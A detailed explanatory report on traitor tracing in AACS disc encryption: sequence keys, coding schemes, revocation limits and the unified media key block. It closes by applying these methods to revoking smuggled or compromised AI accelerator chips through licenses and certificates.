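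3. It uses the media sequence key to decrypt the 10-byte entry for its row. The result is an 80-bit number called the variant data, D_v. If its key in this column is on the stolen list, the player gets a link key instead and goes on to another column, as in CPRM.
4. It computes the media key variant, K_mv = AES-G(K_m, D_v ‖ another constant). The last ten bits of D_v are the variant number, from 0 to 1,023, which usually tells the player which file of encrypted title keys to use.
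5. It combines the media key variant with the disc's Volume ID to get the volume variant key, K_vvu = AES-G(K_mv, ID_v). This key unlocks the title keys for the player's own variants.

The main difference from CPRM is that CPRM's block leads every good player to the same media key, while the sequence key block leads different players to as many as 1,024 different results. The sequence key block also uses the AES cipher instead of C2, and a player must have the media key before it can use any of its sequence keys. Each sequence key block therefore works with only one media key block, and a player that AACS LA has revoked in the key tree can't use its sequence keys on its own.

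In CPRM, the matrix protects the recording, whereas in AACS the media key does. If pirates defeated the sequence keys completely, they would still need a working set of device keys to decrypt a new film, but AACS LA would find it harder to trace them.

The key block takes little space. With 4,096 rows, each column takes about 41 kilobytes. The variants of the film itself take far more.

### One code within a film, another across films

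Jin and Lotspiech say the variants should take up no more than 10% of the disc. They equate this with eight extra minutes on a two-hour film, though a tenth of two hours is 12 minutes. Their example has 15 varied segments, each with 16 two-second variants. Since the film needs one variant of each segment anyway, the extra video is 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes, which is within either limit.

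Sixteen variants in each of 15 segments allow 16¹⁵ combinations, more than enough to give every player in the world its own version of each film. But if every combination were valid, pirates with two players could mix segments and produce an innocent player's version. Jin and Lotspiech therefore use only 256 combinations, which differ as much as possible. They call this choice the inner code.

One way to construct the code, called a Reed-Solomon code, is to treat each version as a straight line. Each version has two numbers, a and b, each with 16 possible values, and shows variant a + bx in segment x, calculated in a number system with 16 elements. Two different lines cross at most once, so any two versions share a variant in at most one of the 15 segments.

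Any two versions have at most one segment in common, so two legible segments from one player are enough to identify its version. The other 13 segments help when pirates mix versions. If two pirates combine their copies, one of them supplies at least eight of the 15 segments. An innocent version matches the mixture in at most two segments, one from each pirate, so the best match belongs to a pirate. This works for up to three pirates, but with four, an innocent version could match the mixture as well as any pirate's version does.

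A single film has only 256 versions, too few to distinguish a billion players, so the outer code gives each player a different series of versions over 255 films. This code can also be a Reed-Solomon code. Each player gets four numbers, each with 256 possible values, which is enough for 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, players. These numbers define a cubic curve, and the curve's value at film x is the player's version of that film. Two different cubics meet at most three times, so two players get the same version of at most three of the 255 films.

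Jin and Lotspiech found that no single code of this kind meets all the requirements. With 16 variants per segment, a Reed-Solomon code has about 16 usable positions. If it served four billion players, two players could have the same variant at up to seven of those positions, which makes it hard to trace pirates who mix their copies. Using 256 variants in each of the 15 segments would add 7,650 seconds of video, more than the length of the film.

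Using two codes also reduces the number of keys the player has to store. A player needs 15 variant keys for each film, or 3,825 keys for 255 films. Jin and Lotspiech put these keys on the disc instead, in a separate encrypted table for each version of the film. The player stores one sequence key per film and uses it to decrypt the table for its version. At 16 bytes per key, 256 tables of 15 keys take only about 61 kilobytes.

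### Narrowing a billion players down to one

Suppose there are a billion players and a pirate uses one of them to publish the variant keys of one film after another. Each film has 256 versions, so about one player in 256 has the leaked version. If AACS LA assigned the versions at random, the number of innocent players that match every leaked film would fall by a factor of about 256 with each leak.

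| Films recovered | Innocent players expected to match all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 million |
| 2 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.000004 |

After four films, there is still about a one in five chance that some innocent player matches the pirated copies as well as the pirate's player does. After six, the chance is about four in a million. With the cubic curves, four films identify the player exactly, because four points determine a cubic.

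This calculation assumes that one player leaked every film. A pirate with several players can switch between them, and then no single player matches the whole series.

### Several players leaking together

Accusing the player that matches the most leaked films can implicate an innocent one. *Efficient Traitor Tracing* (Jin, Lotspiech and Megiddo, 2006) gives an example in which four pirates take turns until they have leaked 20 films, so each of their players matches five. Among a billion players, roughly 15 innocent ones would also match five or more by chance, outnumbering the four guilty players.

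They looked for groups instead. The four pirates together account for all 20 films, and there is only a 3 or 4% chance that some group of four innocent players would too. There are about 4 × 10³⁴ possible groups of four, but each has only about a 1 in 64 chance of matching any given film and would have to match all 20.

For N players, q versions of each film and m leaked films, the expected number of innocent groups of size T that match everything is

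C(N,T) × (1 − (1 − 1/q)^T)^m,

where C(N,T) is the number of ways to choose T players out of N. The part in the large brackets is the chance that at least one of T players has the leaked version of a film. AACS LA can collect films until the result is as small as it likes. Each further film reduces it by a factor of about q/T, which is 64 for four pirates and 256 versions.

The table gives the approximate number of films needed to reduce the expected number of innocent groups to one in a million, with a billion players.

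| Players leaking together | 64 versions per film | 256 versions | 1,024 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 33 | 22 | 17 |
| 9 | 93 | 56 | 40 |
| 16 | 210 | 112 | 76 |

The column for 256 versions agrees with Jin and colleagues' figures for four and nine players. They summarize it as about six films per pirate, though the number rises slightly faster in larger groups. Accepting a chance of one in a thousand instead of one in a million reduces the number of films only slightly.

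With the same code, the highest score is certain to belong to a real pirate if there are at most nine pirates and AACS LA has recovered 256 films, almost five times the 56 in the table. AACS LA would also need to know beforehand that there were at most nine pirates, which it rarely could.

The group method doesn't need this information. It looks first for one player that accounts for every film, then for a pair, then for three, and stops at the smallest group that works. This search becomes very slow for large groups, but Jin and colleagues considered it manageable for the group sizes AACS LA was likely to face.

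Some members of the group may still be innocent. Pirates could use one player for most of their leaks and the others only occasionally, hoping that AACS LA would revoke the first and miss the rest. An innocent player might then fill one of the remaining places in the group by coincidence. To check for this, AACS LA takes each combination of members in turn, assumes that they are guilty, removes the films they account for, and calculates the chance that the other members fit the remaining films by coincidence. If a player looks guilty only under some of these assumptions, Jin and colleagues advise waiting for more films before revoking it.

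In simulations where four pirates took turns leaking 20 films, the method usually identified exactly those four. When the pirates chose a player at random for each film, one player often accounted for more than six of the 20, and sometimes for nine or ten. The method still identified the other three, but with less confidence. With six pirates and 32 films, it identified a group made up entirely of innocent players in 6 of 100 simulations, consistent with the formula's upper limit of 9.5%. Two more films would have reduced that limit to about 0.005%.

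In practice, there would probably have been enough films for tracing. With 256 versions of each film, the fifty or so HD DVDs whose title keys were reportedly online in January 2007 would have been enough to identify a group of eight leaking key sets.

The formula assumes that pirates don't know which versions other players have. If they did, they could choose their leaks to incriminate an innocent owner. A pirate who knows only the versions on a few stolen players has to guess the versions on the others.

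### Can pirates change the marks?

Tracing also depends on the marking assumption, which is that pirates who have two variants of a segment can publish either one but can't make a third valid variant. Jin and Lotspiech say the founders of AACS found this assumption acceptable, without giving their reasons.

The assumption is safe for leaked keys, because variant keys are random numbers and combining two of them doesn't produce another valid one. Freedom to Tinker called the keys strong watermarks, because attackers can't remove the identifying information without losing access to part of the film.

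Tracing is weaker for leaked copies of the film, because the evidence is a faint signal in the picture. The mark has to survive ordinary processing such as recompression and changes of resolution. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* (Meerwald-Stadler) notes that pirates who have several copies of the same content can use them to estimate the watermark. They could then try to make it unreadable.

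To hide the version by removing marks, a pirate with one player would have to destroy them in at least 14 of the 15 segments, because two legible segments identify the version. AACS LA can also allow for mistakes in reading a watermark when it estimates the chance of accusing an innocent player, so such mistakes would be less of a problem.

Forging another valid mark would do more damage, because the evidence would then point to players uninvolved in the leak. If pirates could turn any two variants into any other valid one, the number of films needed would grow at least as fast as the square of the number of pirates. Jin and colleagues thought such forgery was more realistic for documents and software than for audio and video. They cited no tests of actual watermarks, so their figures are best read as lower limits for copies of films.

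### Tracing again after a revocation

Once AACS LA has identified a leaking player, it can revoke the player's device keys in the next media key block. The player then can't open new films, but its sequence keys remain useful to the pirates. They can buy a second player, use its device keys to compute the media key, and combine that with the first player's sequence keys. The leaked variants would then point to the first player, which AACS LA has already revoked, and AACS LA couldn't identify the second.

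AACS LA therefore has to revoke the sequence keys too. It does this with the same link keys and conditional columns as CPRM.

That is enough to revoke a CPRM device, but AACS LA also needs to keep tracing the pirates. Suppose they have all the keys of revoked player A and undetected player B, and the block has four columns. An honest player B would open the first column with its key, get a variant and stop. The pirates can instead use A's key there to get a link key to the second column, then open that column with B's key. By continuing through the columns, they can choose among up to four variants.

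If AACS LA uses the same variants in every column, it can't tell which column a leaked variant came from. The leak could then appear to come from an innocent player, or match a combination of keys that no player has.

Jin and Lotspiech solved this by using different variants in each column, so that a leaked variant also reveals its column. But each column then has fewer variants, and most innocent players only ever use the first column. If four columns share 256 variants, each has only 64, and tracing nine pirates takes 93 films instead of 56.

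The number of columns depends on how many players AACS LA has revoked. The formula for CPRM's matrix also gives the chance that an innocent player has lost all its sequence keys. The table shows how many revocations keep this chance below one in a million. The table's last two columns are for a film with 1,024 versions.

| Columns in the block | Revocations if 4,096 rows serve all players | Revocations if 64 rows serve one model | Versions per column | Films needed to trace four players |
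|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 130 | 2 | 256 | 22 |
| 8 | about 800 | 12 | 128 | 27 |
| 18 | about 2,500 | 39 | 57 | 35 |

The scheme weakens with every revocation, and with enough columns AACS LA can no longer trace anyone. Subset difference has no such limit.

### Tracing to a model before tracing to a player

The third column of the table applies because Jin and Lotspiech did not want to spread each manufacturer's keys over the whole matrix, since a careless or dishonest maker whose keys all leaked could then expose nearly every key in it. They therefore divide the 4,096 rows of each column of the matrix into 64 clusters of 64 keys. Each model gets one cluster in every column, a series they call a slot, and all its players take their keys from those clusters. There are 64² = 4,096 slots, about the number of makers and models that AACS expected, and each has room for 64³ = 262,144 players.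 A maker that produces more can have several slots.

AACS LA can then trace in two phases. In the first phase, it gives all players in a cluster the same variant, so each column needs only 64 variants and a block of four columns needs only 256 versions. Two films identify the slot. In the second phase, AACS LA issues new blocks in which all other slots share one variant, and it uses the remaining variants to tell apart the players in the suspect slot. By the same reasoning as for the cubic curves, three more films would identify one player among the 262,144.

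The second phase can't begin until discs with the new blocks are on sale, and pressing and shipping alone took about a month in 2007. Studios also order their blocks well before a film's release, as Jin and Lotspiech later noted, so AACS LA would probably have to wait longer than a month.

AACS LA can also stop after the first phase. According to Jin and Lotspiech's *Hybrid Traitor Tracing*, this choice can vary by film without any change to the players. One of their examples has 512 versions and 32 clusters of 16 keys. To trace only to a model, the studio uses 32 versions and puts 16 copies of each version's key table on the disc, one for each key in the cluster. The disc still has 512 tables, so this takes no extra space.

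Jin and Lotspiech give two reasons to stop tracing once the player model is known. First, if a design flaw makes keys easy to extract, pirates may have extracted them from hundreds of players, too many to trace one by one. Those players are all the same model, however, so AACS LA has to identify only that model, and the maker might be able to fix the flaw with a firmware update. The second reason is privacy, because people were still debating whether a licensing agency is even entitled to revoke a player because its owner made unauthorized copies.

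Slots confine the damage from a flawed model, but they also make that model's keys run out sooner. With 64 keys per cluster, 32 revoked players together hold about half the keys in their slot. Jin and Lotspiech preferred a matrix with 16,384 rows, which would allow about four times as many revocations for the same number of columns. Even so, in 2009 they estimated that a system with 1,024 versions would be overwhelmed after about 40 revocations. By then AACS had adopted their replacement, the unified media key block, which they said had no such limit.

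## How far AACS used tracing, and why not further

AACS LA designed its players to use sequence keys but did not require studios to put a sequence key block on their discs, and Felten and Halderman could not find a disc that had one. In January 2007 Freedom to Tinker asked readers to report any such disc, which would be easy to recognize because the block is a separate file. When Felten posted there a month later, he had neither seen nor heard of one. That spring, after the first discs that revoked leaked keys came out, an anonymous reader passed on forum reports that those discs had no sequence keys either.

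Later documents are less informative about actual discs. In 2009 Jin and Lotspiech wrote that AACS had deployed sequence keys. That was true of the specification and the players, but it doesn't show that any studio had pressed a film with variants. AACS LA's *AACS Content Provider Agreement* (2012), the license for studios, still lists sequence keys among the system's keys.

AACS LA learned from attackers' posts that WinDVD and PowerDVD had been compromised. The accounts of AACS cited so far don't mention any player that AACS LA identified by tracing. This is only weak evidence that it never identified one that way, because it could revoke a traced player without announcing how it had found it.

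### Were identical media key blocks a mistake?

Felten thought AACS LA had neglected a second tracing tool by listing the same 512 processing keys on every disc. The key published in February 2007 therefore narrowed its source only to one of 512 groups, each containing about 0.2% of all possible players.

A reader, Steph, objected that processing keys are for distributing keys, that sequence keys are for tracing, and that using the same processing keys for every film was sound. Felten replied that Naor and colleagues' paper also describes tracing through the key tree. Another reader noted that the paper gives a single procedure for choosing the groups, which depends only on which players the center has revoked. Anyone following it would put the same block on every disc until the next revocation.

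Steph was probably right about what AACS LA intended, since it raises the version number of its blocks only when the revocations change. But Felten was right that the key tree could do more. IBM applied for a patent in early 2007 on a block that uses the tree to trace leaked films, and AACS LA later adopted that design.

However, varying the blocks would have achieved little in February 2007. It helps only against attackers who publish processing keys, and they could have published title keys instead, which are the same for every player. The evidence would also have pointed to a software player whose weaknesses hobbyists were already discussing in public.

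### How many pirates sequence keys could handle

Cryptographers soon found limits to the sequence key design. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis on AACS´ Traitor Tracing Against Mix-and-Match Attacks*, considered pirates who know how AACS LA assigns film versions to players. They assumed that AACS LA accuses the player whose assigned versions match the most leaked films.

In the design described in the previous section, with 255 films and 256 versions of each, twenty pirates can frame an innocent player. For about 19 of the films, one of them has the same version as the victim, and they leak that version. If they spread all 255 leaks evenly among themselves, each pirate matches the leaked version for about 13 films and the victim matches it for about 19, so AACS LA accuses the victim.

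In a simplified setting, Zhu and colleagues found that any 20 pirates among a billion players could frame some innocent player. With 26 pirates, the chance of framing one particular player was 39%. A group as small as six could avoid having any member identified. These figures must come from different parameters, because in the 255-film design a pirate always has the highest score if there are at most nine pirates.

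The attack is less serious if AACS LA keeps the assignment of versions secret. Jin and colleagues' method, which looks for the smallest group that explains every leak, is also harder to fool than a simple count. Zhu and colleagues promised a later analysis with more realistic assumptions.

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* concludes that AACS LA could revoke at most 85 players in the same 255-film design. Any two players share at most three sequence keys, so 85 revoked players could together hold all 255 keys of an innocent player.

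That is a worst case. If the revoked players were chosen at random from a billion, the first innocent player would lose all its keys after about 650 revocations, judging by the formula for CPRM's matrix. AACS LA's specification allows up to 65,536 rows of keys, while the analysis assumed 256. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu also warned that their description might not match the actual implementation.

By Jin and Lotspiech's estimate, tracing would fail at about 40 revocations, well before either limit, because pirates can combine the sequence keys of revoked and undetected players. In *Practical tracing traitors*, Lotspiech and Jin (2009) argued that this problem affects every system that gives players as few keys in common as possible. Such a system traces well until the first revocation and then gets worse. They suggested that a key tree, in which many players share some keys, might trace better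 over the life of a system.

These limits don't explain why the first discs had no sequence keys. AACS LA had not yet revoked anyone, so the mechanism was at its strongest, and the known attacks used only two programs. The limits may have mattered later. In 2007 a conference accepted Jin and Lotspiech's paper on a replacement, though they withdrew it because IBM was commercializing the design. A studio that began making variants that year would have paid for a mechanism whose inventors already had a better one.

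### The unified media key block

The replacement, the unified media key block, does the work of the media key block and the sequence key block with device keys alone. The film still has a few short segments with several variants each. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* specification and Jin and Lotspiech's paper together describe the process:

1. AACS LA divides the players into subsets of the key tree, as for an ordinary block, and gives each subset one of up to 1,024 media key variants. Several subsets may share a variant.
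2. The player finds its subset and computes the processing key as usual. When it decrypts the subset's 16-byte entry, it gets a media key variant instead of the media key.
3. With the same processing key it also decrypts a 10-bit variant number, which identifies the variants it should play.
4. The media key variant unlocks one row in a table of title keys. All rows lead to the same title keys for the ordinary parts of the film, and to different ones for the varied segments.

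A leaked variant now points to a subset of the tree. In the eight-device tree, suppose a pirate has device 5, and each film has four versions:

| Film | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Pirate leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {0, 1} | {2, 3} | {4, 5} | {6, 7} | version 3 |
| Second | {4} | {5} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7} | not used | version 2 |

The first leak reduces the suspects to devices 4 and 5, and the second identifies device 5. With 1,024 versions, AACS LA can descend about ten levels of the tree per film, so four films would identify one player among 2³¹.

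Revocation doesn't weaken this method, because a revoked player has no key for any subset in a new block. Its device keys therefore add nothing to a pirate's collection, whereas revoked sequence keys do. Jin and Lotspiech estimated that the unified block could trace about 10,000 traitors with 1,024 versions.

Tracing in as few as four films requires AACS LA to see each leak before it prepares the next block, but studios order blocks long before the discs go on sale. Jin and Lotspiech therefore proposed preparing blocks in batches. For the first batch, AACS LA divides the tree into about 32,000 subtrees and uses a code to vary each subtree's version from film to film. After enough leaks have identified a subtree, it prepares a second batch to distinguish the players in that subtree.

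By the formula for sequence keys, four leaked films per batch would be enough to identify a single pirate with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. Each block would take about 730 kilobytes, a tiny part of a Blu-ray disc's capacity.

### Years of testing, or hours?

The unified block also speeds up tests on cloned players. In Naor and colleagues' method, a test shows only whether the clone plays the disc. With a unified block, the clone plays one of 1,024 versions, so each result narrows the search much more. Every licensed player can also use the test block, so a clone cannot easily detect the test.

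If a clone contains keys from t players out of N and there are q versions, the number of tests is about

t log₂ N / (log₂ q − log₂(t + 1)).

The tracer spreads the versions over t + 1 groups, one for each traitor and one for everyone else. Each answer therefore moves the search about log₂(q/(t + 1)) levels further down one traitor's path. Jin and Lotspiech compared the two methods for four million players and 1,024 versions, using simulations for the new one. The times below assume one minute per test.

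| Key sets in the clone | Tests, older method | Time | Tests, unified block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 6 weeks | 35 | 35 minutes |
| 50 | 15 million | 29 years | 250 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 100 million | 190 years | 600 | 10 hours |
| 200 | 1 billion | 1,900 years | 1,600 | 27 hours |

Jin and Lotspiech say that 100 million one-minute tests would take 15 years, but the correct figure is about 190 years. Their summary that the unified block reduces tracing time from tens of years to hours is roughly right for a clone with keys from 50 players.

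Tracing the known attackers never required that many tests. For a clone with one key set and consistent behavior, the older method needs at most about 230 tests, which take less than four hours. Slow testing therefore can't explain why AACS LA made so little visible use of tracing in 2007. It would have become a problem only if pirates had combined keys from dozens of players.

### Obstacles on ordinary Blu-ray discs

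Older players cannot read unified blocks, and AACS LA's specification treats them as revoked in every such block. The specification therefore requires prerecorded discs to contain a sequence key block as well. A pirate could then use an older player to leak films, and AACS LA would have to trace that player with sequence keys, despite their limits. The unified block could be fully effective only after the older players had disappeared or AACS LA had cut them off.

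Using media key variants also removes a safeguard for standalone players. Key conversion data otherwise keeps stolen device keys from working directly in a PC program, but under the specification, players calculate a media key variant without it.

In the patent application *Unified Broadcast Encryption System*, Jin and Lotspiech (2009) proposed a software substitute. A program on the disc, such as the one BD+ uses, would convert the number a player gets from the block into its media key variant, and could use a different conversion for each part of the tree. A copying program would have to use the conversion matching its actual keys, or the result would be useless. The method would also allow about 32,000 variants instead of 1,024.

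It is doubtful that any of this reached ordinary Blu-ray discs. The forum administrator for the copying program MakeMKV, mike admin, wrote that the unified block was "never used on any discs" of the original AACS. He had good reason to follow changes in the format, but his claim conflicts with AACS LA's rule that discs must contain both blocks. Perhaps AACS LA didn't enforce the rule while few or no players needed the new block. A survey of discs could show whether any contain it, because every media key block begins with an unencrypted type number. The survey could also look for sequence key blocks after 2007, which mike admin's post doesn't mention.

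### What the studios would have gained

Several readers of Freedom to Tinker offered practical explanations for the limited use of tracing. One suggested it was unnecessary because all the hackers were using the same two software players. Ray Cromwell thought studios were using the smallest and safest set of features to get discs to market. Another reader wondered whether the software for preparing discs could produce sequence keys. These were guesses by outsiders, but they fit the slow response to the first leak.

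Tracing was even less attractive for software players because copies of the same product shared keys. A perfect trace of a film copied with WinDVD would have identified only the product to revoke, which AACS LA already knew.

This explanation no longer holds from May 2007, when SlySoft decrypted new discs with keys from a player it had kept secret. AACS LA could still look for that player's keys inside AnyDVD, but once SlySoft supplied keys from a database, variants on the discs would have been the obvious way to trace the player.

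By then the question was whether tracing was worthwhile. Freedom to Tinker concluded that sequence keys would not make AACS much more effective against smart attackers. An estimate based on Felten's model, assuming perfect tracing and a 100-day revocation delay, is that studios keep about 3% of their protected revenue. To get even that, a studio must prepare watermarked variants and give up as much as a tenth of the disc.

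Each studio also pays for its own variants, but all the studios benefit when AACS LA revokes a pirate's player, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. No studio or AACS LA document cited here confirms that this influenced their decisions, but it would explain why an optional feature went unused.

Cromwell argued that the model was too pessimistic because it left out prosecution. If software makers required activation with a credit card, AACS LA might trace leaked keys to a person, and the threat of prison would deter more people than the loss of a player. He said DirecTV, the American satellite broadcaster, had reduced piracy by combining revocable keys with severe penalties. Another reader replied that pirates would use stolen players or copy the activation details from computers left for repair. Cromwell's plan would also require a separate key set for every copy of a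 program, but software makers preferred to share sets.

### Other ways to fight copying

The industry put effort into other defenses. According to IT Pro, the Blu-ray Disc Association responded to the 2007 attack by speeding up the introduction of BD+. In 2014 AACS LA sued the makers of DVDFab, a Chinese copying program, in a federal court in New York, and won a preliminary injunction that March.

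AACS LA doesn't need to know which player the defendants broke to bring a lawsuit like this, because the company advertises its program under its own name. The lawsuit also doesn't require cooperation from player makers or changes to the discs. But an American injunction has limited force against a foreign company, and DVDFab remained on sale. The long case against SlySoft in Antigua had similar limits.

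Lawsuits may have made tracing seem less necessary, but they were probably not the original reason, because AACS LA did not sue DVDFab until seven years after Felten noticed that the discs had no sequence keys. A lawsuit also cannot replace tracing when the pirates are anonymous and publish films instead of selling a program.

### Tracing on Ultra HD discs

The best evidence of tracing on commercial discs comes from Ultra HD Blu-ray. AACS LA has described AACS2, which protects these discs, as separate and distinct from the original AACS, and the discs don't work in players that support only the original. AACS LA could therefore design AACS2 without supporting older players.

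According to mike admin, AACS 2.1 corresponds to the unified block and first appeared on the Ultra HD discs of *Fury* and *The Patriot* on 22 May 2018. TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* partly supports this. It reports that Arusoft, a Russian company that sells the copying program DeUHD, said the main film file on these discs had a new format with extra information for tracking the player used to decrypt it.

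Both descriptions come from people who make or support copying software. They had examined the discs and agree that AACS 2.1 added forensic information, so it probably did. AACS LA had not answered TorrentFreak's questions when the article appeared, and neither source reports that AACS LA traced anyone this way.

Attackers had found a way around AACS 2.0, and pirated copies of Ultra HD films began to appear late in 2017, so AACS LA introduced the variants. The next month, Arusoft released a version of DeUHD that opened the new discs, and copies of *Fury* were online within hours.

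Arusoft said its program removed all "redundant data", and TorrentFreak took this to suggest that it also removed the forensic marks. But a program that deletes only the unused variants still leaves one variant of each segment in the copy, which is the evidence that tracing needs. To hide the source, Arusoft would have had to destroy the watermarks or mix variants from several players.

mike admin described a second kind of tracing in AACS 2.x. He wrote that licensed players always insert a mark into the decrypted video, with the player's model and serial number, and that it survives recording from the screen or the HDMI cable. If he is right, the mark could identify an individual machine from a single copy, with no need to compare several films.

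The mark has a weakness that Jin and Lotspiech described years earlier. An attacker who extracts the keys and decrypts the film with other software can leave the mark out, so it works best against someone who records the output of an intact player. MovieLabs' *ECP Spec v1.3*, from the Hollywood studios' joint technology organization, recommends forensic watermarking for a similar purpose. It concedes that nobody can stop people from filming a screen, but says a watermark can help deal with the copies.

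## Applying this to compromised AI chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run large AI models, such as the GPUs that Nvidia sells to data centers. Like a Blu-ray player, it leaves the factory with secret keys inside and may end up with an owner who wants to misuse it. A key tree would work for these chips just as it does for players, but it is harder to find a counterpart to the new discs that revoked players cannot decrypt.

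### Reasons to revoke a chip

Smuggling is the most pressing reason to revoke AI chips. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, but some still reach China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, traced them through university purchases, Southeast Asian transshipment and a $4.6 billion importer. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A smuggled chip's keys may still be secret and its firmware intact, so its location may be the only problem.

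An attacker may instead extract a chip's attestation key, the private key it uses to sign statements about its identity and software. Any computer that has the key can pose as that chip. The authority would want to revoke the stolen identity, wherever the chip itself is.

The third case is a chip whose owner has disabled a limiter. Several proposals would build a limiter into the chip, such as a cap on how much it can compute without permission. An owner who removes the cap also removes the part of the chip that would carry out a revocation order. The authority can then act only by withholding something the chip needs from outside.

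### What existed at the end of 2026

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centers, which customers could choose to install. It became Fleet Intelligence, a free service that checks Nvidia's chips as follows, according to Nvidia:

1. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration while it runs.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
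3. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference values, which Nvidia generates with each version of the chip's firmware.
4. The service reports a pass or a fail, once a day or on demand.

A chip that fails the attestation step keeps working. The program on the server is read-only, and the result appears on the customer's dashboard. Nvidia offers this step only for its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the Hopper generation, including the H200, which the US government has allowed some Chinese customers to buy.

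The software also helps locate chips. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the signed data includes network delays, which Nvidia and government inspectors can compare with the registered address. Wccftech reported that the service indicates which country a chip operates in.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would also keep checking customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for operators who don't comply.

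Congress was meanwhile close to requiring something similar. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that negotiators agreed in early December to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. A June version of the act, in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-center chips. The mechanism has to show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Regular audits, statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, and location checks over the network would all qualify.

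The act would let the government find out that a chip had gone missing, but it creates no way to turn the chip off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its license before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

### What could play the part of the new disc

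AACS LA could revoke a player because the player needed a new media key for each new film. An accelerator in a data center has no such need, because its owner can train a model, or run an openly published one, with the firmware and software already on the machine. If an authority broadcast a message that only unrevoked chips could decrypt, a revoked chip would still work. Broadcast encryption can therefore enforce revocation only if the chip regularly needs a new secret.

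The closest match is an expiring license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator gets another license.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding such a scheme to existing chips through a firmware update, and estimates that this could take less than a year. The chip needs three fairly common features. It must accept only firmware signed by its maker, or the owner could install a version without the license check. It must block a return to older firmware, which lacks the check. It also needs protected memory to record which licenses it has used, or one license could be reused forever.

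Firmware updates are a poorer substitute for the disc. A maker can encrypt an update so that revoked chips can't install it, but the old version keeps working on those chips, so the owner loses only what the update would have added, such as support for new software.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are more like a film. A developer who lets customers run a model in their own data centers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them. A revoked chip would be unable to unlock any later release. But this protects only that developer's models, and a single broken chip is enough to leak a model's weights. Someone with a leaked title key still needs the disc, but someone with leaked weights has the entire product and can run it on any suitable hardware.

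The authority could also revoke the chip's certificate, the signed record that ties its attestation key to its maker. AACS LA blocks player programs on PCs this way, and the same weakness applies here. Revocation matters only when the chip has to show its certificate to a verifier that rejects revoked ones, such as a cloud customer, a model developer or a license server. An owner who uses smuggled chips privately never has to show the certificate to anyone.

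| | Broadcast encryption | Certificate revocation | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's action | leaves the chip out of the next message | lists the chip's certificate | stops renewing |
| What holds the chip back | it can't decrypt the new secret | the verifier refuses it | its own limiter |
| If the authority never notices the problem | the chip keeps its access | the chip keeps its access | the chip stops, unless someone renews the license |
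| If the owner has disabled the limiter | still works | still works | no effect |

The third row gives the best argument for licenses. Like the scheduled expiry of shared keys in AACS, an expiring license cuts off a chip that nobody knows is missing. If each license covers 90 days of full use, a thief who can't renew it gets at most 90 days of work. If the thief can keep renewing it until the authority finds out, say after 200 days, the limit is 290 days. A shorter license reduces both figures, but operators then have to renew more often.

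The methods also work together. A license server can check the list of revoked certificates before it issues a license, so every chip must be checked against the list to get one.

### The cost for 16.8 million chips

For a fleet of 2²⁴ chips, about 16.8 million, of which the authority has revoked 10,000, the two tree methods compare as follows.

| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
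| Keys stored in each chip | 25 | 301 |
| Secret memory in each chip | 400 bytes | 4,816 bytes |
| Encrypted entries, at most | about 107,000 | 19,999 |
| Message size with 16-byte entries and subset identifiers | 2.1 megabytes | 420 kilobytes |

If 10,000 revoked chips are scattered at random, subset difference needs only about 12,500 entries, or 260 kilobytes. Even the worst case is under half a megabyte, while the weights of a large model can take up about a terabyte. Revoking a million chips would take at most 42 megabytes, so message size is not the obstacle.

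Most accelerators don't need a broadcast, because a license server can send each connected chip its own license. With a 64-byte digital signature per chip, one round of licenses for the whole fleet totals about a gigabyte, which a single server could send in minutes.

Broadcast encryption is still useful when everyone gets the same file, such as a model that a developer releases on drives to data centers without an internet connection. Operators also would not have to tell a server which chips they have. A fleet with many independent developers would need either one of the public-key versions of the tree or one agency that prepares the messages for all of them.

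### Chips that never need an update

AACS LA couldn't change discs that had already been sold, and chips already in use pose a similar problem. Petrie's scheme reaches an existing chip only if someone installs the new firmware. An honest data center might do so to keep its support contract, but a smuggler with a working chip on old firmware has every reason not to.

The Chip Security Act would do little about these chips either. The June version covers chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data center would be covered only if it changed hands or left the country, and the act does not apply to chips in the United States.

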